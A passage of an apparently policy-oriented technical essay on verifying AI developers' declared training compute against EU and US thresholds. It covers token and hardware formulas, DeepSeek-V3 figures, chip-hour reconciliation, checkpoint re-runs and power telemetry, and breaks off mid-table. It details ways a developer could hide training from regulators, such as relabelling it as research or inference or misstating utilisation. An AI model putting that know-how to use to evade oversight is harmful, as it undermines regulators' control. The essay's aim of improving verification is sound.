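Other proposals allow smaller margins. The Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, such as ignoring some minor parts of the model's structure. For the main run in the example, that is at most 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, far too little to hide the synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would not require detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for it. The synthetic data is 18% of the total in the example, so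 it would qualify for this exemption. Erben and colleagues argue that errors of this size rarely matter because thresholds work on the scale of factors of ten. That is true for most models, but not for those close to a threshold.

### Exposing a selective count

The simplest remedy is to prescribe one method before developers calculate their totals. If every developer had to use the token formula with the same list of inclusions, none could calculate the total in several ways and submit the lowest. Until the Commission uses its power to set such a method, officials can at least compare a developer's method with the one it used for its previous models. A developer that switches from the hardware formula to the token formula just as it approaches 10^25 should have to explain why.

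A fixed method wouldn't show whether the developer left something out, so Casper and colleagues want itemised reports. The Commission already expects developers to document their assumptions, method and uncertainties. An itemised report would go further and list the compute of every activity, including the excluded ones. Our developer's report would have one line for the main run and another for the 10 trillion generated tokens, stating how many it kept. The developer could still argue that the tokens don't count, but an official would see the argument and the 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP it would exclude. If the developer left out the line, it could no longer defend the omission as a reading of the rules. A separate line for the teacher model would also be a good compromise on distillation, since it would let the regulator spot an unusually capable student without adding the teacher's compute to the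 student's total.

Erben and colleagues want developers to report both the hardware and token estimates and compare their geometric mean (the square root of their product) with the threshold. For the main run in the example, the mean is 9.6 × 10^24. Averaging is reasonable when the difference between the estimates is unexplained, but it isn't ideal when the developer can explain it. If the whole gap is recomputation, the lower figure is correct under the guidelines, and the average includes work that shouldn't count.

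The two estimates are more useful as a check on each other, provided that the hardware estimate covers all the chips used for the project. If our developer generated its synthetic data on a separate cluster and reported both estimates for the main run only, they would differ by 14%, which recomputation could explain. Including the data generation raises the hardware estimate to about 1.23 × 10^25, 36% above the token estimate of 9.0 × 10^24. Recomputation can explain at most 33%, and only if the developer repeated the entire forward pass. As long as the chip and token counts are accurate, the developer has to account for the rest.

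## Recomputing the figure from chips, time and tokens

A developer that accepts the formula and the list of inclusions can still use false numbers. It might lower the reported compute by understating the chips' utilisation, the number of training tokens, the length of the run or, if its model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the number of active parameters. But all four numbers describe the same run, so changing one tends to make another look odd.

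### How the inputs constrain each other

The hardware formula and the token formula count roughly the same operations. Setting them equal gives the model utilisation that the run must have reached:

U = 6 · P · D / (N · L · H)

In the example run, 10,000 H100s could have performed 2.56 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days at peak speed. Training on 15 trillion tokens took 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, so model utilisation was 35%. If the developer claims it used only 10 trillion tokens, the calculated compute falls to 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP and utilisation to 23%. A rate that low is possible, but the developer has to explain why its chips ran so slowly. Claiming 67 billion parameters instead of 100 billion has almost the same effect.

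Understating the training time raises the implied utilisation. A developer using the hardware formula could report 15 days instead of 30 and get 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If the verifier knows that the model saw 15 trillion tokens, 15 days would require 70% utilisation, and anything under 10.5 days would require the chips to exceed their peak speed. A developer that reports the true chips and time but claims 25% utilisation gets 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is only enough for 10.7 trillion tokens.

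Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its methods, gives 30–50% as typical utilisation for large runs. Erben and colleagues give a wider range of 20–60%. Chips fall short of their peak performance mainly because they wait for data from memory or for the results of other calculations. Hardware failures are a weak explanation for low utilisation. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures every three hours during Meta's Llama 3 training reduced utilisation by only about 1%.

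A developer could still underreport its compute while keeping the implied utilisation within the typical range. The developer in the example could claim 12.8 trillion tokens, which would hide 15% of its compute and imply 30% utilisation. A developer that reached 50% utilisation could claim 30% and hide 40% of its compute. Comparing the claimed utilisation with that of the developer's other runs on the same chips would narrow the plausible range.

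A developer can also change two inputs together. Reporting ten trillion tokens and 20 days gives 35% again, so the formula doesn't reveal the change. But the developer still had 10,000 chips for the other ten days, and must falsely attribute those 2.4 million chip-hours to other work.

Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than a factor of ten between the two estimates as evidence of non-compliance. This threshold is far too lenient when the verifier has the chip count and training time. For a run with 35% utilisation, overstating compute tenfold would imply that the chips exceeded their peak speed, and understating it tenfold would imply a utilisation of only 3.5%.

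### Checking DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek published the figures needed to try this calculation on V3. The model has 37 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market.

- Compute: 6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- Chip time: 2.664 million hours × 3,600 = 9.6 × 10^9 seconds
- Speed per chip: 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second

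The H800's peak for 16-bit numbers is 9.89 × 10^14, so utilisation was about 35%.

The active parameter count needs checking first because it affects the result most. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks called experts, and each token passes through only eight of them, plus one that every token uses. Using the model's total of 671 billion parameters in the token formula would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too high and well above the European threshold.

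Anyone can recount the active parameters, since DeepSeek released the model. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) lists the size of each component. Attention takes 187 million parameters in each of 61 layers, or 11.4 billion in total. In 58 of those layers, nine active experts of 44 million parameters each add another 23.0 billion. The three remaining layers and the tables that convert tokens to and from numbers bring the total to about 37.5 billion, which is consistent with DeepSeek's figure.

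The training time can be checked against a later DeepSeek paper. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54.25 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours, which is within about 0.1% of the original figure. The paper also reports 19.9 seconds per training step, which implies 62.9 million tokens per step, or almost exactly 15,360 texts of 4,096 tokens. Engineers like to use multiples of 1,024, and 15,360 is 15 × 1,024. An invented speed would be unlikely to produce such a number by accident, though a careful forger could pick the number first and calculate the speed from it.

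This agreement is only limited evidence that the figure is right. The 2.664 million chip-hours are exactly 14.8 times 180,000, DeepSeek's rounded figure for the chip-hours needed to train on a trillion tokens. So DeepSeek apparently calculated the total from a typical speed instead of adding up the hours its chips were in use. The total may therefore leave out time lost to failures and restarts. Both papers also come from DeepSeek itself.

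Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* found no evidence that DeepSeek underreported its costs, and considered the amount of training data normal for a model of this size. That seems right, since the published numbers are consistent with each other and describe an ordinary run. But they can't rule out that DeepSeek left out some tokens along with the hours spent on them. Ruling that out would require records of every job on the cluster.

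### Why the same run has five utilisation figures

V3's utilisation is 35% only under one set of conventions. Other reasonable choices give anything from 17% to 44%.

| Operations counted | Peak speed, FLOP per second | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Token formula | 9.89 × 10^14 (16-bit) | 35% |
| Token formula | 1.5 × 10^15 (8-bit, slower form of the chip) | 23% |
| Token formula | 1.98 × 10^15 (8-bit, twice the 16-bit peak) | 17% |
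| With attention to earlier tokens | 9.89 × 10^14 (16-bit) | 39% |
| With attention to all tokens | 9.89 × 10^14 (16-bit) | 44% |

A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. Chips handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and DeepSeek used both to train V3. Epoch AI calculated that the run reached 23% of the 8-bit peak, and attributed this low figure to the time needed to move data between experts on different chips. The same number of operations per second, measured against the 16-bit peak, makes V3 about as efficient as other large runs.

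The estimate will be wrong if a developer combines a utilisation figure from one format with a peak speed from the other. Multiplying 17% by the 16-bit peak would give about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP for V3, half the true figure, even though both inputs would look genuine. The European Commission's guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its number format. The opinion article *Please Report Your Compute* recommends that developers publish the number format along with their training compute.

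Profiling software can introduce another twofold error. According to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, some profilers (programs that count a model's operations) count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, while chip specifications usually count two. A verifier can avoid both errors by asking for tokens per second, which doesn't depend on the number format or on how anyone counts operations.

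The higher figures in the table include attention, which the token formula leaves out. Zhao and colleagues count about 250 billion operations per token, while the formula gives 222 billion. Using their count raises the estimate for V3's pre-training to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is the better estimate under the European rules. The 44% figure also includes comparisons with later tokens, which the model doesn't use.

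Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours to train, according to a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison. The token formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies that the chips averaged 35% of their 16-bit peak, the same as for V3. A more detailed count by Erben and colleagues, 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, implies 37%. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* assumes 30% for a hypothetical run about a thousand times larger than Llama's. A developer claiming 23% on the same basis would be noticeably less efficient than Meta or DeepSeek. An inexperienced team or an unusual design could explain the difference, but the developer's logs should show what took the extra time.

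### What the developer's records prove

**Scheduler logs** record which chips each job held and when. They show the number of chips and the training time, including failed starts that a calculation from average speed would miss. They don't show how fast the chips worked or what they computed. Monitoring tools often report "utilisation" as the share of time a chip was busy, which can exceed 80% even when the chip reaches only 35% of its peak speed. Erben and colleagues also warn that this measure can't distinguish between two programs sharing a chip.

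**Throughput logs** record how long each training step took and how many tokens the model processed. Adding up the tokens from every step gives the total, and dividing that by the time taken gives the speed. If every step of V3's pre-training had 62.9 million tokens, a full log would have about 235,000 entries. A developer could write a program to fake them, but the slowdowns and restarts would have to match the scheduler's record of the same weeks. Matching that record is much harder if a cloud company holds it.

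**Checkpoints** are copies of the model that a developer saves during training so that it can resume after a failure. They are the best evidence of the number of parameters, and a dated series shows how quickly training progressed. If the first checkpoint, saved at what the developer says was the start of training, already performs well, the model probably started from an earlier one, whose training counts under the European rules. Checkpoints alone don't establish how much text the model was trained on between them, although re-running a short stretch of training could test the developer's account.

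**Data-loader records** list the text that the developer fed to the model, in order. They give the most direct count of training tokens because they include repetitions. In one example in the Commission's guidelines, a model with 2.6 billion parameters is trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times over, for a total of about 10 trillion. A developer that reported the size of the dataset as its token count would understate the compute by a factor of 164.

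Because the developer's own software produces most of these records, Erben and colleagues concede that comparing estimates can't detect a consistent fraud, and that direct verification would require giving the regulator or a trusted third party access to the hardware.

### Estimating operations from power

Electricity use can provide a check on chip time that doesn't rely on the developer's software. Epoch AI estimates a training cluster's power by multiplying the chips' rated power by 1.82 for the rest of the servers and by 1.08 for cooling and other overheads. The 10,000 H100s in the example are rated at 700 watts each, so they would need 13.8 megawatts, or 9.9 gigawatt-hours over 30 days. Real servers draw less. Researchers who measured an eight-chip H100 server during training saw a peak of 8.4 kilowatts, against a rating of 10.2, which would reduce the total to about 8.2 gigawatt-hours.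 A 20-day run would use only about 5.4 gigawatt-hours, so a meter reading of 7 or 8 would contradict a developer's claim of 20 days.

One researcher also tried to estimate the number of operations. The experiment ran small simulated training jobs on two linked Nvidia V100 chips, in 88 configurations, ten times each. The estimator had no access to the jobs' code and used only the chips' power draw, their memory activity and the traffic between the two chips. A separate program counted the true number of operations.

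The first version of the estimator subtracted the energy used for idling, overheads and moving data, then divided the rest by the energy per operation. The researcher set these values using two-thirds of the configurations and tested the estimator on the others, repeating this for 200 random splits. The median error was 15.1%. Using power alone reduced it to 12.9%, and a small neural network using all the signals reduced it to 10.4%.

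The researcher then tried to make the estimates too low by interrupting or slowing the jobs, choosing unusual training settings and limiting the chips' power. Limiting power didn't work. The most effective approach raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst single estimate was 41% too low, an error that would make a run of 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP appear to be at the European threshold. The neural network was the most accurate estimator on honest jobs but the most vulnerable to this manipulation. Interruptions also made the monitoring program count one job as four, so a verifier would do better to add up the compute over a whole period than to rely on the program to find where a run begins and ends.

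An error of 10% would be small enough to expose the false claim of 10 trillion tokens, which hides a third of the compute. At 25% the case would be doubtful. It's unclear how well the results carry over to a real data centre, because the V100 is several generations old, the jobs trained on random tokens and the same person played both sides. The readings came from the chips' own sensors. The rules of the experiment prohibited tampering with them, but a real developer might do so. However, power alone worked nearly as well as all the signals together, and a verifier can measure power with its own meters.

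### What the finished model adds

A verifier without reliable records can work backwards from the model's size. If the developer has released the parameters, anyone can count them. For closed models, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates size from how many obscure factual questions a model answers correctly, because storing facts takes parameters. Li tested 201 models from 27 developers on 1,311 questions. The estimates are ranges, or only lower bounds for models that refuse many questions. The usual alternative, inferring size from the cost of serving the model, is uncertain by a factor of two or more.

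Li's method has a further drawback for mixture-of-experts models. A model's knowledge correlates more closely with its total number of parameters, which explains 67% of the variation, than with its active number, which explains 41%, but the token formula needs the active number. In V3, the total is 18 times the active number.

Even an exact parameter count is a poor guide to training compute without the number of tokens. In the Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, while one with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

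Li's other test may be more useful to a verifier. It distinguishes models that share parameters or training history from models trained independently, because related models tend to give the same wrong answers about rare facts. If a developer declares that it trained a model from scratch in a small run, but the model makes the same mistakes as an older, larger one, the verifier should ask whether training started from the older model's parameters.

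Analysts can estimate a model's training compute from its capability, without knowing its size. Epoch AI takes models with known compute and fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score on each of many standard tests. It uses these curves to estimate the compute that would produce a new model's scores, then combines the estimates and checks them by leaving some scores out. The method relies on scaling laws and works best when the models being compared use similarly efficient algorithms.

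Estimates of training compute based on capability are very uncertain. Epoch AI assigns its records one of three confidence levels, with 90% intervals of about a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. Even at the best level, the interval for an estimate of 9 × 10^24 FLOP runs from 3 × 10^24 to 2.7 × 10^25, and an estimate must exceed 3 × 10^25 for its whole interval to be above the European threshold. Such estimates can therefore reveal that a developer has reported only a tenth of its compute, but they can't settle a dispute over 20%. Erben and colleagues suggest using them for spot checks on models that developers place clearly below the threshold, which seems the right use.

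When a verifier estimates training compute from benchmark scores, algorithmic progress can make an honest developer appear to have underreported. Llama 3 70B used about twice as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 and scored worse, which Epoch AI attributes to V3's better design. A verifier who calibrated the estimate on Llama models would conclude that V3 had used more than twice its declared compute. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given score every nine months, a curve fitted to models 18 months older than the one being checked overestimates its compute by a factor of four. Newer reference models would help, but most of their developers don't publish their compute.

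Distillation produces the same error, because the student model's total leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. A verifier should ask whether the model was distilled from another before accusing its developer of hiding chips.

Reinforcement learning further weakens the relationship between compute and capability, because a fairly small amount of compute can greatly improve reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, although R1's main reinforcement learning stage took only about a fifth as much compute as V3's pre-training. To estimate this, Epoch AI had to assume that DeepSeek used 1,024 questions per step, with 64 answers to each. Half as many questions would halve the estimate. Epoch AI also counted eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, because V3's attention takes more compute when the model writes long answers. A verifier therefore can't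 rely on the token formula alone for this stage, and needs to know how many answers the model generated.

Reasoning models also score higher when they use more compute to answer each question. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on several measures from around the time developers expanded reinforcement learning, introduced written reasoning and used more compute for inference. Because these changes came within a few months of each other, it is hard to tell how much of a model's score reflects its training. One of the four measures, based on a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Tests with such tight limits may help a verifier estimate training compute more reliably, though this would need to be checked on models whose compute is known.

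## Checking whether training was booked as research, evaluation or inference

A developer that omits part of a training run from its report still has to explain what its chips were doing at the time. It can say they were used for research, evaluation or inference, since honest developers use a lot of compute for all three. To test that explanation, a verifier needs to know how much compute these categories normally use and whether the developer's work in them accounts for the chip-hours.

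### How companies divide their computing bill

AI companies generally count computing for customers and computing for research and development (R&D) as separate costs. R&D includes final training runs as well as experiments, synthetic data, failed runs and models that the company never releases. Hardly any companies publish a breakdown of the R&D total.

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their total R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. In an Epoch AI analysis, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared those totals with the estimated cost of training the models each company released. They had already done the same for OpenAI.

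| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The shares are rough because Denain and Wu had to assume a range of utilisation rates and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on its Hailuo video models, one of which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without Hailuo, the share falls to about 12%. Z.ai's total leaves out the cost of hardware the company owns.

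Denain and Wu also warn that they measured spending rather than operations. Chips used for research sit idle longer between jobs, so they perform fewer operations per dollar. If OpenAI's research reached half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs would still account for only about 18% of the operations.

So a very large research budget is normal, and a developer could hide a training run inside it. Suppose a developer trains two equally large models, which together take 19% of its R&D spending, and books one of them as research. The declared model then appears to take about 9.6%, like OpenAI's. Denain and Wu's method wouldn't reveal the second model if it stayed in-house, because they count the training of released models, and the second model's training would be included in the remainder.

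### Where the categories overlap

Developers sometimes miscategorize training without intending to deceive. An engineer might start a run to test a new design, like the result, and keep training the model until it becomes the product. The label "research" was right at the start, and nobody has much reason to change it later. But the European exclusion for research no longer covers the run once the parameters it produced are in the product.

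Synthetic data causes a similar problem. The model that writes training text may run on the same servers that handle customer requests. This work is inference, but the European cumulative count includes it when the data stay private. Evaluation also consists largely of generating answers, and if the developer later trains on the best of them, the evaluation has also produced training data.

Training and inference overlap most in reinforcement learning. In each step, the model writes answers to a batch of problems, and a program or another model scores them. The training software then updates the parameters and sends them back to the chips that write the next batch of answers. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which writing answers took about 70%, 85% and over 90% of the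 time. In the paper's own measurements, with shorter answers, it took 49% to 58%. Developers use the same software to write these answers as they use to serve customers, so an automatic labelling system could easily classify the work as inference.

*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a report on two Cantonese-language models, gives an unusually complete record of its training compute. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers took 1,697 chip-hours, or 2,472 including failed attempts. The other listed training stages took 327 in total. Generating answers took 81% of the reinforcement learning time for the smaller model and 87% for the larger, so booking that work as inference would remove about 1,400 chip-hours from the training total. The project started from existing models, so the proportions would be very different for a model trained from scratch.

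Counting hours also overstates how much compute such a label would hide. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating it. If the model trains once on everything it generates, generation accounts for only a quarter of the operations, however long it takes. That share rises if the developer discards many of the answers instead of training on them.

A verifier with access to the developer's records can usually tell whether a model was generating answers for reinforcement learning or answering customers. Training software stores the answers with their scores and loads new parameters after every update, perhaps every few minutes. A server that answers customers normally keeps the same parameters for days or weeks.

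### Accounting for every chip-hour

Chip-hour reconciliation starts from the developer's whole fleet of chips instead of the declared training run. The verifier works out how many chip-hours the developer had, subtracts those with a documented use and asks what the rest could have trained. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call this compute accounting in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Developers can also use it to defend themselves. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) says a company could prove that it trained nothing above a threshold by showing that its verified work adds up to the full capacity of its data centres.

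Suppose the developer in the earlier examples has 50,000 H100s and the verifier checks one quarter (2,190 hours). The fleet has 50,000 × 2,190 = 109.5 million chip-hours available. The declared training run used 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. The last column of the table shows how much training could be done with the chip-hours in each category at 35% utilisation.

| Declared use | Chip-hours | Training that would fit |
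|---|---|---|
| Training | 7.2 million | 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Inference | 70 million | 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Research | 20 million | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Idle | 12.3 million | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Total | 109.5 million | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP |

The categories add up to the right total, but this is weak evidence that they are accurate, because the developer can adjust any one of them to make the sum match. A training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 8 million chip-hours, and every category except declared training is large enough to hide one.

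The verifier therefore converts the documented work in each category into hours. For inference, the formula is:

hours explained = tokens × operations per token / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Suppose the developer recorded 71 trillion tokens, counting both those its model read and those it wrote. The model has 100 billion parameters, so each token took about 2 × 10^11 FLOP. An H100 can perform at most 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. If the servers reached 10% utilisation, the tokens would account for 40 million chip-hours.

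The developer declared 70 million, so 30 million are unexplained. At 35% utilisation, they would be enough for this much training:

30 million × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.35 = 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the European threshold but well below the American threshold of 10^26, which the developer could reach in those hours only at about 94% utilisation. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say the key argument in compute accounting is that too few unverified hours remain for a violation. A Californian verifier could accept that argument for this quarter, but would have to add any unexplained hours from the quarters before and after, since a run can last longer than three months.

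Reconciliation is much worse at finding small additions to a declared run. The developer's model is at 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and another 10^24 would bring it to the European threshold. That would use 0.8 million chip-hours, or 0.7% of the fleet's total, and nobody can measure inference that precisely. For a model this close to the threshold, the verifier has to check the training run itself.

### How solid the gap is

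The estimate of 30 million missing hours depends mostly on the 10% utilisation figure. If the servers reached only 5.7%, the same tokens would account for all 70 million hours. Baker and colleagues note that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and the hardware. A developer may have good reasons for low utilisation, such as keeping servers ready for the busiest hour of the day or accepting lower efficiency to answer faster.

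The verifier can narrow down the utilisation estimate by replaying some recorded traffic on the developer's servers and measuring how many tokens they process in an hour. If that gives a range of 8% to 12%, the gap is between 20 and 37 million hours, and either figure is large enough to need an explanation. The gap would be too small for a 10^25 FLOP run only if utilisation was below about 6.5%.

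If a verifier assumes high utilisation, training is harder to hide, but honest developers who use their chips inefficiently are left with hours they can't explain. Baker and colleagues suggest using the best rate achievable in practice instead of a theoretical maximum, and possibly helping developers to reach it. Alternatively, they write, a verifier could estimate the total operations from power use and limit how much repeated calculation it will accept, or it could compare the chips' physical signals with those of verified work, as Kimpson (2026) did with electric current in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*.

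Repeated calculations use up chip-hours without adding to the declared total, so a developer could claim repetition that never happened and use the time for something else. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared at 10^25 FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. That is 50% more than declared, whereas recomputing activations can add only a third. Without repeated calculations, this run would have taken about 6.3 million chip-hours instead of 7.2 million. The remaining 0.9 million chip-hours would be enough to take the model past 10^25 FLOP.

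The token count also needs checking. Invoices are a good place to start, because customers complain when a bill is too high. But *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposed framework for auditing AI services, points out that providers charge for reasoning tokens that customers never see, so customers can't confirm that part of the count. Free users receive no invoice. A developer trying to pass off training hours as inference would have a reason to inflate the counts for both hidden reasoning tokens and free use.

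### Re-running a sample of the work

A developer could make its records account for every hour of compute by inventing work. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that developers keep a transcript of each training run, containing the data, the settings and a series of checkpoints, so that an inspector could check it against records from the chips. Re-running whole transcripts would be impractical because, as Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) observe in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, a government would need as much compute as all the developers it audits.

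The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints, loads the first, trains it on the data listed for the segment between them and compares the result with the second. The two won't match exactly, because chips round numbers and don't always add them in the same order, so the verifier allows for the small differences that appear when the same segment runs twice.

Choi and colleagues added a test that uses less compute and can cover every segment. A model predicts text especially well just after training on it, so each checkpoint should do best on the data from its own segment. Testing 1% of the data takes about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, which for the example run is about 94,000 chip-hours, or $190,000 at $2 an hour. Re-running segments takes additional compute.

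They tried both tests on falsified transcripts of a language model with 124 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than today's largest. The test that needs less compute exposed transcripts that joined two runs or contained invented checkpoints. It also detected when the developer had trained on less data than it claimed. It missed undeclared extra data, the falsification that lowers a compute figure, because a verifier can't test for text it doesn't know about.

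Re-running the affected segments did expose the extra data. Choi and colleagues concede that a verifier could still miss small amounts of data added to a few segments. This limitation matters when looking for a few harmful documents, but it is tolerable in a compute audit because training on so little extra data uses little compute.

A verifier can check inference in a similar way, by giving the model a recorded question again and comparing the answers. The answers normally vary because the software picks words partly at random. *DiFR* (2025), a study of such checks, handles this by using the same random numbers in both runs. It didn't test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up answers by having a small model draft text for a larger one to check.

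The sample can be small if a large share of the records is false. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives the chance of catching at least one false record as 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the share of records that are false and k is the number of random checks. If 0.1% of records are false, catching at least one with 96% confidence takes 3,200 checks. In the example, 30 million of the 70 million inference hours are false, or 43%. If the developer invented records to cover those hours, six checks would give the same confidence, provided that records are sampled in proportion to their hours and that checking a false record always reveals it.

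A successful re-run shows that the declared data and settings lead from one checkpoint to the next. The verifier can then count the parameters and tokens itself. But it can't tell from a re-run what other chips were doing, so it needs both re-running and reconciliation.

Under Shavit's proposal, each chip would save a copy of its part of the model at random times and keep a hash of it, a short code that changes if the data change. The developer would have to produce a training transcript that accounts for every hash, so an undeclared run would leave unexplained hashes. By Shavit's formula, an inspector would need to examine about 380 of the 50,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of catching a run of twice the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The run has to be that large because copies saved in its first half, before it passes the threshold, don't show a violation. Inspecting that many chips is affordable,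 but they would need special firmware, which many chips already in use may not support.

Exact re-runs are possible. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters so that anyone can repeat any step on different hardware and get the same result to the last bit. *OPEN-1B* (2026) reports that this takes about five times as much chip time as ordinary training. At that rate, the example run would take 36 million chip-hours instead of 7.2 million, which no leading developer would accept merely to make an audit more precise.

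Approximate re-runs are more realistic, but they need a secure site because the transcript contains the developer's code, data and parameters, which are some of its most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart want a data centre that both sides trust not to leak them. In 2024, they estimated that partial re-running was one to five years away, but thought developers could start keeping registers of chip use within a year. Regulators could sensibly require the registers first, because nobody can re-run work from 2026 in 2030 if the records are gone.

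Reinforcement learning is the biggest technical gap. Choi and colleagues' protocol relies on a random data order that depends on the complete dataset, so that a developer can't design data afterwards to fit a false history. In reinforcement learning, the data is generated during training, so the developer can't set the order in advance. A verifier can still re-run individual steps, but the protocol protects less well against a carefully forged transcript.

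### Private, missing and consistently false records

Customer privacy limits how much inference a verifier can re-run. Baker and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic offer some customers a service that stores none of their data, so a verifier cannot re-run that inference. The limit comes from privacy rather than storage, which Baker and colleagues estimate would add around 0.01% or less to the cost of inference.

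Baker and colleagues suggest deleting the data after a few days, letting large customers keep their own logs, or storing only a random sample. They also consider relying on small customers' own reports of what they used. But a customer might not notice if a somewhat smaller model answered, so the developer could claim more chip-hours than the work took.

Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that records hashes of all data entering and leaving a data centre. The verifier would receive only the hashes, but could later ask the developer for the data behind a few of them and have it checked in a secure facility. This would stop a developer from inventing three months of customer traffic once an audit begins. The device is still a design, and it would require physical monitoring of the building to ensure that no other connection exists.

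**Missing records** are common in honest research, because jobs crash, people leave, and few engineers write up experiments that fail quickly. Treating every undocumented hour as training would be too harsh, because it would put the developer in the example at several times the European threshold just for keeping incomplete records. A fairer rule would require full records only for jobs above, say, 100,000 chip-hours. A job of that size performs about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP at 35% utilisation, little more than 1% of the threshold. Smaller experiments wouldn't need full records, but the verifier would look for series of jobs in which each one continues from the previous one's checkpoint.

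**A false category with genuine records** is the hardest case. Suppose the developer had booked its 30 million hidden hours as research instead of inference. Inference would then be 40 million hours, which the number of tokens would fully account for. Research would be 50 million, and the declared run would make up 12.6% of R&D hours, almost the same as Z.ai's share of spending. Because the developer really did the work and falsified only its category, the logs, data and checkpoints could all be real, and every segment would pass a re-run.

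Re-running a job doesn't show why the developer ran it, so the verifier has to look at the job's size and what happened to the model afterwards. Sorting research jobs by chip-hours is an easy first step. Most experiments are small, and one that takes 8 million chip-hours should have a written purpose, a budget and an approval that predate it. The verifier can then trace its checkpoints to see whether a product was built from them, whether another model was trained on the model's outputs, or whether the company's own engineers use it every day. If the developer has only stored the model, "research" may be an accurate description, at least until somebody uses it.

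## Telling training from inference by telemetry and power draw

A developer's own records are weak evidence. A verifier can also measure what the chips are physically doing, because training and inference draw power in different patterns. This can expose training recorded as inference or idle time, but not training recorded as research, since legitimate research also involves plenty of training.

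### Why training has a rhythm

In a large training run, thousands of chips work on the same step. Each one calculates how its share of the data should change the model's parameters, then the chips exchange their results and start the next step together. They draw much more power while calculating than while communicating, so the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls with each step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) puts the frequency at about one cycle per second, but *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measured swings with periods ranging from one second to tens of seconds.

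Engineers study these swings because they can strain the electricity grid. Scher and Thiergart note that power use fluctuated by tens of megawatts across the data centre while Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes hardware to smooth the swings, reports that a large cluster may shed 80–95% of its load in a fraction of a second, every few seconds. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes how power also drops when all the chips wait for a checkpoint to save.

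Servers that answer users have no such common rhythm. A model first reads the prompt, which takes a short burst of power, and then writes its answer one token at a time at lower power. Because users send their requests at different times, these fluctuations mostly cancel out across servers. The total power draw of 10,000 servers fluctuates only about 100 times as much as that of a single server if they fluctuate independently, compared with 10,000 times as much if they fluctuate together.

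Inference can still produce a regular power pattern in some conditions. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded 405 serving runs on up to four chips in *LLM-PowerTrace*. When they kept the number of requests constant, requests tended to finish together and new ones tended to start together, so power rose and fell with each round. Ordinary user traffic is less orderly, but a company processing a large batch of documents might produce a similar pattern.

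### Three places to measure

Three studies from 2026 tested whether a verifier could recognise training from telemetry or power draw. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari) used counters built into Nvidia's chips. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp) used a current probe clamped around a chip's power cable. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a meter on the power supply of a whole data centre.

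| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
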